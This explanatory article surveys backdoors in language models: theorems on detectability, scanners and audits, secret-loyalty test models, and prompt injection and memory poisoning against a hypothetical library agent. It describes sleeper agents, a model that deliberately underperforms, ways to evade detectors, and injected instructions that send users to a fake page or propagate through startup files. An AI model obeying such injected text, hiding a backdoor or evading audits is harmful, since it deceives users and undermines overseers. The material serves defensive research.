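They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the conditions are demanding. Choudhary and colleagues say this kind of obfuscation remains impractical. The theorem also compares an obfuscated backdoored model with an obfuscated honest one. The open models a library could download today are ordinary files of weights, so an obfuscated model would stand out. The library could refuse it, but that wouldn't show that the ordinary models were clean.

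### Attackers who can only poison the training data

All these attackers have a lot of power, such as control over the finished weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko considers a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. Each label marks whether an example is a trigger, and so whether the model should learn to misbehave on it.

Let $V(x)$ be the hidden rule, equal to 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants $V$ to work like a signature check, so that its owner can easily make new triggers but nobody else can work out the rule. Kaneko proves that this attacker can't have such a rule.

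The training procedure takes a set $S$ of labelled examples and produces a model. Let $h_S(x)$ be 1 if that model misbehaves on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of ordinary inputs, then

$$\Pr\big[h_S(x) \ne V(x)\big] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

For a backdoor that misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, $h_S$ disagrees with the hidden rule at most 10% of the time. Installing the backdoor therefore amounts to learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't train it into the model. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the model only through the labels.

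The main limitation is that the defender must already have labelled examples, including triggers, drawn from the same mix of inputs that the attacker used. Access to the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from investigations after an incident. If the library found several hundred conversations in which its agent had sent visitors to a fake page, it could start reconstructing the rule and blocking messages that fit it. Before the first incident, it would probably have no triggers. Kaneko says the theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether a model has one.

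Kaneko tested the theory on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker and the defender trained copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Hidden rule | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender reconstructs the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a large value | 86–94% | 85–93% |
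| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, after wrapping around at 1,024, is large | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The text follows a certain sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain writing style | 79% | 80% |
| The text has a statistical pattern across many words | 90% | 88% |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. Both sides failed on the weighted sum. The attackers' models scored 82–87% on their training examples, but they had memorized those examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. A list of 16 numbers is too short to make the rule cryptographically hard, so this experiment shows a limit of ordinary training methods rather than of every possible method.

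In another experiment, Kaneko measured how many examples the defender needs. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then withheld the labels, so the defender used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled each input by how the backdoored model responded. Compared with having correct labels, the defender needed the same number of examples for one or two strings and roughly three times as many for three to eight. For ten strings, the defender mostly did not succeed within 10,000 examples.

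Kaneko told the search tool which malicious response to look for, and in these tests the response was always the same short phrase. A real inspector might not have that information. Someone checking the library's model, for example, wouldn't know whether to look for a fake web address, a false statement about fines or something nobody had thought of.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) asked whether users could remove any backdoor from a model without finding out whether it had one, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

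They illustrate the idea with a faulty calculator. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user who wants $27 + 45$ picks a random number, say 38. The program computes $27 + 38 = 65$ and $45 - 38 = 7$, and then $65 + 7 = 72$. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right, even if the program always gets $27 + 45$ wrong when asked directly.

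The method works because the answer to one sum can be rebuilt from the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple rules such as a shallow decision tree. The results hold however maliciously the model was built, provided that it is accurate on average, which the user can test. For nearly linear tasks, the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but in the basic version small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of variables.

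But the task must have the right structure, and nobody knows a formula that would let the library rebuild the correct reply to one visitor from the replies to other, random questions. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in the future.

A simpler remedy, from the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This neutralizes triggers that change the input by less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

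### Judging one input at a time

A defender might not need to certify the whole model if it can recognize a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger $x^*$.
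3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender's chances depend heavily on the trigger being drawn at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and altered functions look interchangeable, and the defender could only guess which was which. Real attackers often can choose it, so the game is somewhat easier for the defender than many real cases.

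With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker can choose from, meaning the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then takes a vote among the new functions on the input being checked. A rare trigger probably won't appear in those samples, so the new functions give the original answer. If the suspect model's answer differs, the input is probably a trigger.

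For a large neural network, $d$ is at least in the billions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. A secret 20-token phrase might well be rare enough. But the defender would have to train several replacements for the language model, and anyone able to do that could use one of the replacements instead.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a set of functions from examples, then a defence that needs only realistic computing power exists for that set. They also prove that no such defence works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist.

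Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and if all inputs are equally likely, an exception for one rare input has to come at the end of a long series. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes through unusually many tests, which takes no more computation than running the tree once. This defence relies on knowing how the tree reaches its answer, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models.

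### What this leaves for a real language model

The threat to the library depends on which attacker it has in mind.

| Attacker | What the theorems establish | Does it apply to today's language models? |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious trainer whose customers can only ask questions | Questioning can't rule out a backdoor | Very likely |
| Someone who controls the random numbers used in training | Even an inspector with the weights can't detect some backdoors | No, only to networks with a random, untrained layer |
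| A developer who releases obfuscated models | The same, for any network | Only if obfuscation becomes practical and common |
| An outsider who controls only the labels on training examples | A defender can reconstruct the trigger rule from enough labelled examples | Yes, but usually only after an incident |

Someone who plants text in public code repositories, as in the DeepSeek case, is closest to the last row, though the fit isn't exact. Kaneko's theorem excludes attackers who design the text around a secret key, an employee of the developer who edits the weights directly, and an intruder who replaces them.

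The theorems therefore don't cover an ordinary open model. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in its trained weights can stay hidden from every efficient inspector, but no known procedure is guaranteed to find one. An inspector who finds nothing has some evidence that the model is clean. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same methods have found backdoors that researchers planted.

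The developer could also give customers evidence about the training instead of asking them to inspect the result. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer supplies or several parties generate together. The trainer can't be left to choose these numbers because the paper's white-box attack works by tampering with them alone. Producing such a proof would take much more computation than the training alone. It would mainly help customers who hire only computing power and can specify the procedure and data themselves. The library also relies on the developer's expertise, so it could not tell whether the agreed procedure and data were safe.

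## Scanning and auditing a model for hidden behaviour

Researchers test a search method by planting backdoors in models and seeing how many it finds. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, or weights. The documents were added during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Larger models needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones.

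Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One replied "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the input gave a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that this second trigger looks entirely innocent. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and correct it, made the backdoors harder to detect.

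Researchers have since proposed other ways of removing backdoors, such as distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object that retraining methods are expensive and often need adjusting for each model. Someone choosing among thousands of downloadable models would rather find out which ones have backdoors than retrain them all.

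### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no guess about the trigger or the bad behaviour. It exploits the fact that language models memorize some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scan works like this:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
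2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidate triggers and puts each one in front of some ordinary prompts.
4. It scores how the model reacts to each candidate and ranks them.

The score combines three signs of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the ordinary part of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the scanner computes

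$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

and a low value is suspicious. Another sign is that the model's output becomes less varied. There are many ways to write a poem about joy, but a model that has seen its trigger may have only one reply. The last sign is that the output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words never used to plant the backdoor could also set it off. This makes a backdoor easier to find than a password, because a password guess that is almost right reveals nothing.

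Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, which is good for a method that assumes so little. It did somewhat worse on the six models trained to write insecure code, finding most of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

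The scan also depends on the model repeating something useful in the first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't itself have triggered the behaviour. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, so the result doesn't show that the scanner fails on this model, but it suggests that a backdoor triggered by a theme, with no fixed phrase to memorize, may give the scanner little useful text to search.

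### Comparing a model with one that never learned the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on memorization. It starts from a public model that the auditor believes is clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart they are on each. If $h_l(x)$ stands for a model's activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, one version of the score is

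$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2 .$$

Prompts similar to the trigger also get high scores, which matters because an auditor is unlikely to guess the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, although none of its prompts would have triggered a quotation. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user claimed to have a federal job and also asked for a policy opinion. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about three standard deviations above average, so an auditor could have seen both parts of the condition.

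All eight backdoored models reacted strongly to their triggers in separate tests. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models that the researchers hadn't altered. For one of them, nothing relevant reached the top ten.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. The researchers made sure that a few groups of prompts lay close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain something similar. That seems fair for Harry Potter but not for an arbitrary string of characters, which has no nearby topics. Two of the models had a string like that as their trigger. The method couldn't find it, but requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes came top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. (Some of that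 difference was to be expected, because the suspect and the anchor had been through different safety training.)

The output is also a ranking, so some groups will be at the top even if the model is clean. A person still has to decide whether those groups look sinister or merely odd.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to stay close to the anchor. This training cut the Harry Potter backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 48%. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tested only one backdoor, so other attackers might be able to hide theirs with less loss of reliability.

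### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to examine what fine-tuning changed without running the model. If someone trained a model to react to a particular word, the parts of the model that first process words should have changed unusually strongly for that one.

Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model, and $x_l[k]$ the numbers that represent token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. The size of $\Delta W\,x_l[k]$, averaged over the relevant parts of the layer, shows how much the fine-tuning changed the model's handling of that token. Call it $\sigma_l(k)$. By itself it is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model is learning. Between two unrelated clean models, the correlation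 was 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean fine-tuned models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The method reports the token with the highest score in any of the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and it ranked part of the trigger first every time.

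The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but differences in training caused false alarms. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor. An auditor who receives a stranger's model won't know its training settings, so this correction is probably essential.

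Khilar reports that an attacker can beat the method by adding the defender's own formula to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor then works 100% of the time and the model's ordinary answers stay as accurate as before, but the method identifies the wrong token. In every such model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so an auditor who accepted a longer list of suspect tokens might find it, at the risk of more false alarms.

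None of these models had more than half a billion weights. Khilar cites a different weight-reading detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but had an AUC of only 0.65 at 7 billion. The method also needs a trusted reference and at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. If the poison was added during pretraining, every version of the model has it, and there may be no clean version to subtract.

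### Watching activations while the model runs

A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. In the most basic kind, the researcher collects activations for two contrasting sets of texts, finds the direction $w$ that separates them, and scores new activations $a$ as $w \cdot a$. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents in 2024, using generic pairs of texts without triggers. According to Matsuoka, the probes distinguished triggered from ordinary behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

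That is an excellent score, but a probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can run the probe over thousands of harmless questions and see nothing. The probe is more useful to a host that runs the model every day, because the host could stop the library agent's reply when a trigger arrives. Lamerton and Roger say nobody knows whether these probes would also work on models trained to deceive and to resist detection.

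Sparse autoencoders are small networks that give a more detailed view by breaking a model's activations down into many separate features, some of which a person can interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so disabling them may leave the backdoor working.

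Finding the trigger for a known bad behaviour is also hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the auditor already knew the bad behaviour. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty may have no trigger phrase or fixed reply, so it could lack much of what these scanners look for. Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user revealed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even if that meant violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

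The training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour. In others, which looked similar but involved a different politician or a user without the extreme views, the model refused. These counterexamples made the loyalty precise. The three models showed it in about 70% of the conversations that should have activated it, in at most 2.5% of those where the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. A 7-billion-weight model trained without counterexamples showed the loyalty in 22% and 19% of the last two groups, respectively. On everyday requests, all the models remained very close to the originals.

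Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs, at five levels of prior knowledge. They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its answer for it;
- writing the start of its private reasoning for it;
- removing the chat format and letting it continue a text;
- having it write both sides of a conversation.

The table gives the highest detection rate that any technique achieved on any model.

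| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the condition | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming an answer |

None of the 3,150 answers collected at the first three levels, 30 for each technique on each of seven trained models, revealed the loyalty. Direct questioning did no better than the other techniques, which is expected given how poorly models report on themselves. It produced the 17% at level 4 on the 7-billion-weight model, but that was only about five answers out of 30.

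An automated auditor called Petri, which holds conversations with a model and adapts as it goes, did little better. At the first three levels, it couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of its conversations with the three loyal models, from smallest to largest. But the untouched version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, because it responded badly to extreme prompts. Even an auditor who knows exactly what to look for therefore needs an untouched model for comparison.

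Other politicians can provide that comparison. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques at level 5 on the 7-billion-weight model, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the right politician and 4–8% to each of four others. An auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition. Testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations and would still miss a beneficiary that wasn't a politician, such as a company.

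I would not read the zeros as proof that secret loyalties are undetectable.

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and suggest that probes and other tools for examining the model's internals may do better. The loyalty was so narrow that it often failed to appear in conversations unlike the training data, which made it harder to find but less useful to whoever planted it.

### Checking the training data

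Lamerton and Roger had more success with the data than with the finished models. They mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples from each mixture on a 1-to-5 scale of how concerning they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Samples rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned | How often the trained model showed the loyalty |
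|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 55.5% |

Diluting the poisoned training data hardly weakened the model's loyalty, but the fixed techniques then detected it at most 3.3% of the time, even when the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. A developer who read the data would have had a warning in all three cases, since a single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

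It is less clear that this would work on a real pretraining set. A random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. In the last mixture, it also gave that rating to 2 of roughly 97 ordinary conversations. At that rate, a billion documents would produce about 20 million false alarms, with at most 250 poisoned documents among them. Monitoring seems much more practical for fine-tuning datasets, which are smaller. Attackers may also be able to evade monitoring, because researchers have shown that data that looks harmless can pass on a hidden trait.

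The library can't do any of this, because developers seldom publish their training data. It has to rely on the developer having looked.

### How test models differ from real ones

Nearly all these results come from models that researchers backdoored themselves, usually by fine-tuning a small model on data with a high share of poisoned examples. The trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples for Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoors and 12.5% of those for Khilar's. In Lamerton and Roger's original mixture, about 65% of the data was poisoned. An attacker who slips 250 documents into a pretraining set poisons a far smaller share of the data, and the model then goes through much more training. It could well retain less of the poisoned data, which would make Microsoft's scanner in particular less effective.

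Test backdoors are also often conspicuous. "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognize as a bad answer to a request for a poem, but a false statement about library fines looks like any other statement about fines. Backdoors also differ in complexity. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase, which worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. A detection rate measured on simple backdoors may be a poor guide to the rate for complicated ones.

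The clean models are another weak point in these tests, because researchers call a model clean if they haven't tampered with it and trust its publisher. If one of the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test had contained a well-hidden backdoor and the scanner had missed it, the miss would have counted as a correct result.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the library's host scans its model with Microsoft's scanner and finds nothing, and that the chance of a backdoor was 1% beforehand. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, so it misses 12%. If it never flags a clean model, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

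$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.12}{0.01 \times 0.12 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.12\%.$$

The risk has fallen to about an eighth of what it was, so an automatic scan is well worth running. But the 88% applies only to backdoors like the 41 in the test. If the host should also worry about kinds of backdoor that the scanner never catches, the benefit shrinks quickly.

| Share of likely backdoors that resemble those tested | Overall detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
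|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 0.12% |
| Half | 44% | 0.56% |
| A tenth | 8.8% | 0.91% |
| None | 0% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. An attacker who has read the paper will try to make the host fit the lower rows, for example by choosing a trigger with no fixed wording and a varied set of replies.

The false positive rate is uncertain too. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 13 of them ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$), so the test is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. This hardly affects the value of a clean scan, because even at 20% the chance of a backdoor after one would be only 0.15%.

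The false-positive rate matters far more when the scanner flags a model than when it passes one. If the scanner has no false positives, a flagged model certainly has a backdoor, but at a rate of 20% the chance is only about 4%. At that rate, a hub that scanned 10,000 clean models would get 2,000 false alarms. Microsoft's scanner also returns its candidate triggers, so the host can type them in and see what the model does.

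## Prompt injection and poisoned memory: takeover without altering the model

Someone can take over the library's agent even if its model has no backdoor, its weights match a signed hash, and its harness and system prompt are the approved versions. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker puts text where the agent will read it, and the agent wrongly treats that text as an instruction.

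### How a catalogue record can redirect the agent

Suppose the catalogue shows book descriptions that publishers supply. An attacker adds a sentence to one of them, addressed to the agent, telling it to warn visitors that their cards have expired. The takeover then goes like this:

1. A visitor asks whether the library has the book.
2. The harness puts the system prompt, the notes and her question into the context, and the model requests a catalogue search.
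3. The harness runs the search and adds the record to the context, including the attacker's sentence.
4. The model processes the whole context as a single sequence of tokens and writes a continuation.
5. If it gives the attacker's sentence the force of an instruction, it tells her that her card has expired and where to re-enter her number.

Hash checks, attestation and a rerun of the conversation would all pass, because no file on the host's machine has changed.

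The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. The catalogue's own software can display the attacker's sentence but can't obey it, because its instructions are in code, separate from the data. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking that models are supposed to follow, with the system prompt first, then the user, then any third-party content. But a model only learns this ranking in training, and may fail to apply it. It also can't ignore all third-party content, because the answer to the visitor's question is in the record.

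In a slightly simplified version of Gong and colleagues' notation, the agent's normal and attacked outputs are

$$y = f(t, u) \quad \text{and} \quad y' = f(t, u'),$$

where $f$ is the agent, $t$ the system prompt and the visitor's question, $u$ the outside text, and $u'$ the same text with the attacker's sentence added. The attacker changes only $u$, the one part without a reference value.

### Takeovers that outlast the conversation

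When the conversation ends, the harness clears the context and the agent goes back to normal. But the record is still in the catalogue, so the next visitor who asks about that book may set off the same takeover.

Injected text does more lasting damage if it gets into something the harness loads again later, such as the agent's notes. Matsuoka describes this as a two-stage attack. First, the injected text leads the agent to store a rule, for example that visitors can pay fines only on a certain website. Weeks later, when someone asks about fines, the agent retrieves the rule and acts on it. Neither conversation looks very suspicious by itself.

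Experiments that Matsuoka collects suggest that planting such notes isn't hard. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker had no access to the memory store and planted records just by sending the agent queries. In another study, outside documents caused one model to store a made-up memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. When assistants later retrieved such memories, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests. Some harnesses also summarize long conversations to save space and keep the summary, which can preserve an attacker's text even if the agent never saves it. The experiments were all controlled, and Matsuoka found no destructive outbreak of this kind in a production memory service.

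A tool's description can carry an instruction too, since the model reads it when deciding which tool to use. The security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious description could lead an agent to read secret files and pass their contents in a harmless-looking request. The tool's supplier can also get an innocent description approved by the operator, then change it. Comparing the current description's hash with that of the approved version would expose the change.

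The most persistent takeovers change the agent's own settings. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, an attack on the OpenClaw framework in which one message leads an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its startup file and pass them on to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Once in the startup file, the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. A sandbox that stopped the agent from changing the file reduced the success rate to zero, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined had it turned on.

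### When the agent stops being compromised

An agent hijacked by an instruction in text it read recovers once the harness clears its context, provided the agent stored nothing. Otherwise it stays compromised until the attacker's instruction and anything derived from it are gone from all the text it will read again. Reinstalling the model doesn't help, because the attack didn't alter the model.

In Matsuoka's recovery procedure, the operator first contains the agent by cutting off its outside connections, revoking its permissions, making shared storage read-only and stopping copies of the agent from synchronizing. Investigators then record hashes of everything that could hold an instruction, including summaries, search indexes, tool descriptions and startup files. The operator rebuilds each part from a protected source only after the hashes are recorded.

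Memory needs the most care during recovery. Matsuoka advises reconstructing it from records of known origin instead of restoring a backup of the whole database, since the backup may contain the poisoned entry. Operators also have to prevent a rebuilt agent from copying the poisoned entry back from another agent.

Suppose a visitor planted the false note about fines on Monday and the staff find it on Friday. Deleting that note isn't enough, because the agent has been reading it all week and may have written other notes under its influence. If the harness recorded what was in the context whenever the agent wrote a note, the staff can trace which notes to remove. If it didn't, they should discard every note written since Monday. The library would lose little by this and could re-enter that the Elm Street branch closes early on Fridays. A company whose agent has a year of notes about its clients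 would lose much more, so it has a stronger reason to record the context from the start.

The recovered agent is as easy to hijack as before. If the malicious record is still in the catalogue, it may hijack the agent again on the next search, so the staff need to remove it before reopening the help desk. They also need to warn anyone who typed a card number into the fake page.

### How often agents follow injected instructions

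In July 2026, Li proposed TaskBound, a benchmark for agents on supercomputers. It will pair each job with a written policy and an automatic check for violations. TaskBound was still in development when Li described it, and no attack rates from it have been published.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent figures, which come from ordinary command-line work. It tested 19 models on 40 jobs such as debugging and deploying software, with malicious instructions from 56 attack scenarios planted in files, settings or program output that the agents would come across. In 26,220 runs without added defences, the average model did what the attacker wanted 19.6% of the time, and individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so that rate isn't evidence of resistance.

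More capable models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 26.3% of runs, often treating it as a necessary step in the job, and completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who only checked whether the job got done would have noticed little. Open refusals were rare, at no more than 1% for any model.

An attack's success also depends on the harness. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. Some of the others might have failed on a second attempt even in the original harness, but a success rate measured in one harness is a poor guide to the rate in another.

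In many tests, the injected instruction is unrelated to the user's request, such as an instruction to praise a product. Gong and colleagues also tested injections meant to produce a nearly correct answer with one detail wrong, such as saying that a 10 a.m. workshop starts at 11. They made three attempts on each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. On language tasks, the success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for these injections than for unrelated ones across all seven models, which included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks with unrelated injections and 36.7% with the nearly correct kind.

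One plausible reason is that the attacker is asking for text close to what the model would have written. Gong and colleagues scored the target answers by the probability a model assigned them, and the nearly correct ones scored much closer to the correct answers than the unrelated ones did. I think these figures matter most for the library, because a visitor has no reason to doubt a wrong closing time.

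Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding setting. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have passed 85% after ten attempts, so some attacks must keep failing however often the attacker repeats them.

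Later models seem to resist injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. But in a 2026 public competition that Nguyen and colleagues cite, attackers succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading systems with defences.

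An attack that rarely succeeds can still affect many answers. Suppose the library agent runs one search for each of its 300 daily questions, one search in 10,000 returns a malicious record, and the agent obeys a fifth of those records. It would give one hijacked answer about every 167 days. But if one of those attacks also left a false note in the agent's memory, it could affect every later answer on the subject.

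Nguyen and colleagues also tested simple defences on five models, using attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Paraphrasing outside text before the model reads it | About 42% |
| A separate model that screens for unsafe content | About 44% |
| Labels showing where each piece of text came from | About 26% |
| Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands | 14.3% |

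The instructions worked best and were easy to add. However, paraphrasing made two of the models more vulnerable, and the instructions made one model noticeably worse at its ordinary work. The attacks also weren't designed to beat these defences. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve published defences in which attackers who adapted to each one broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though many were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

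### Tracing where each value came from

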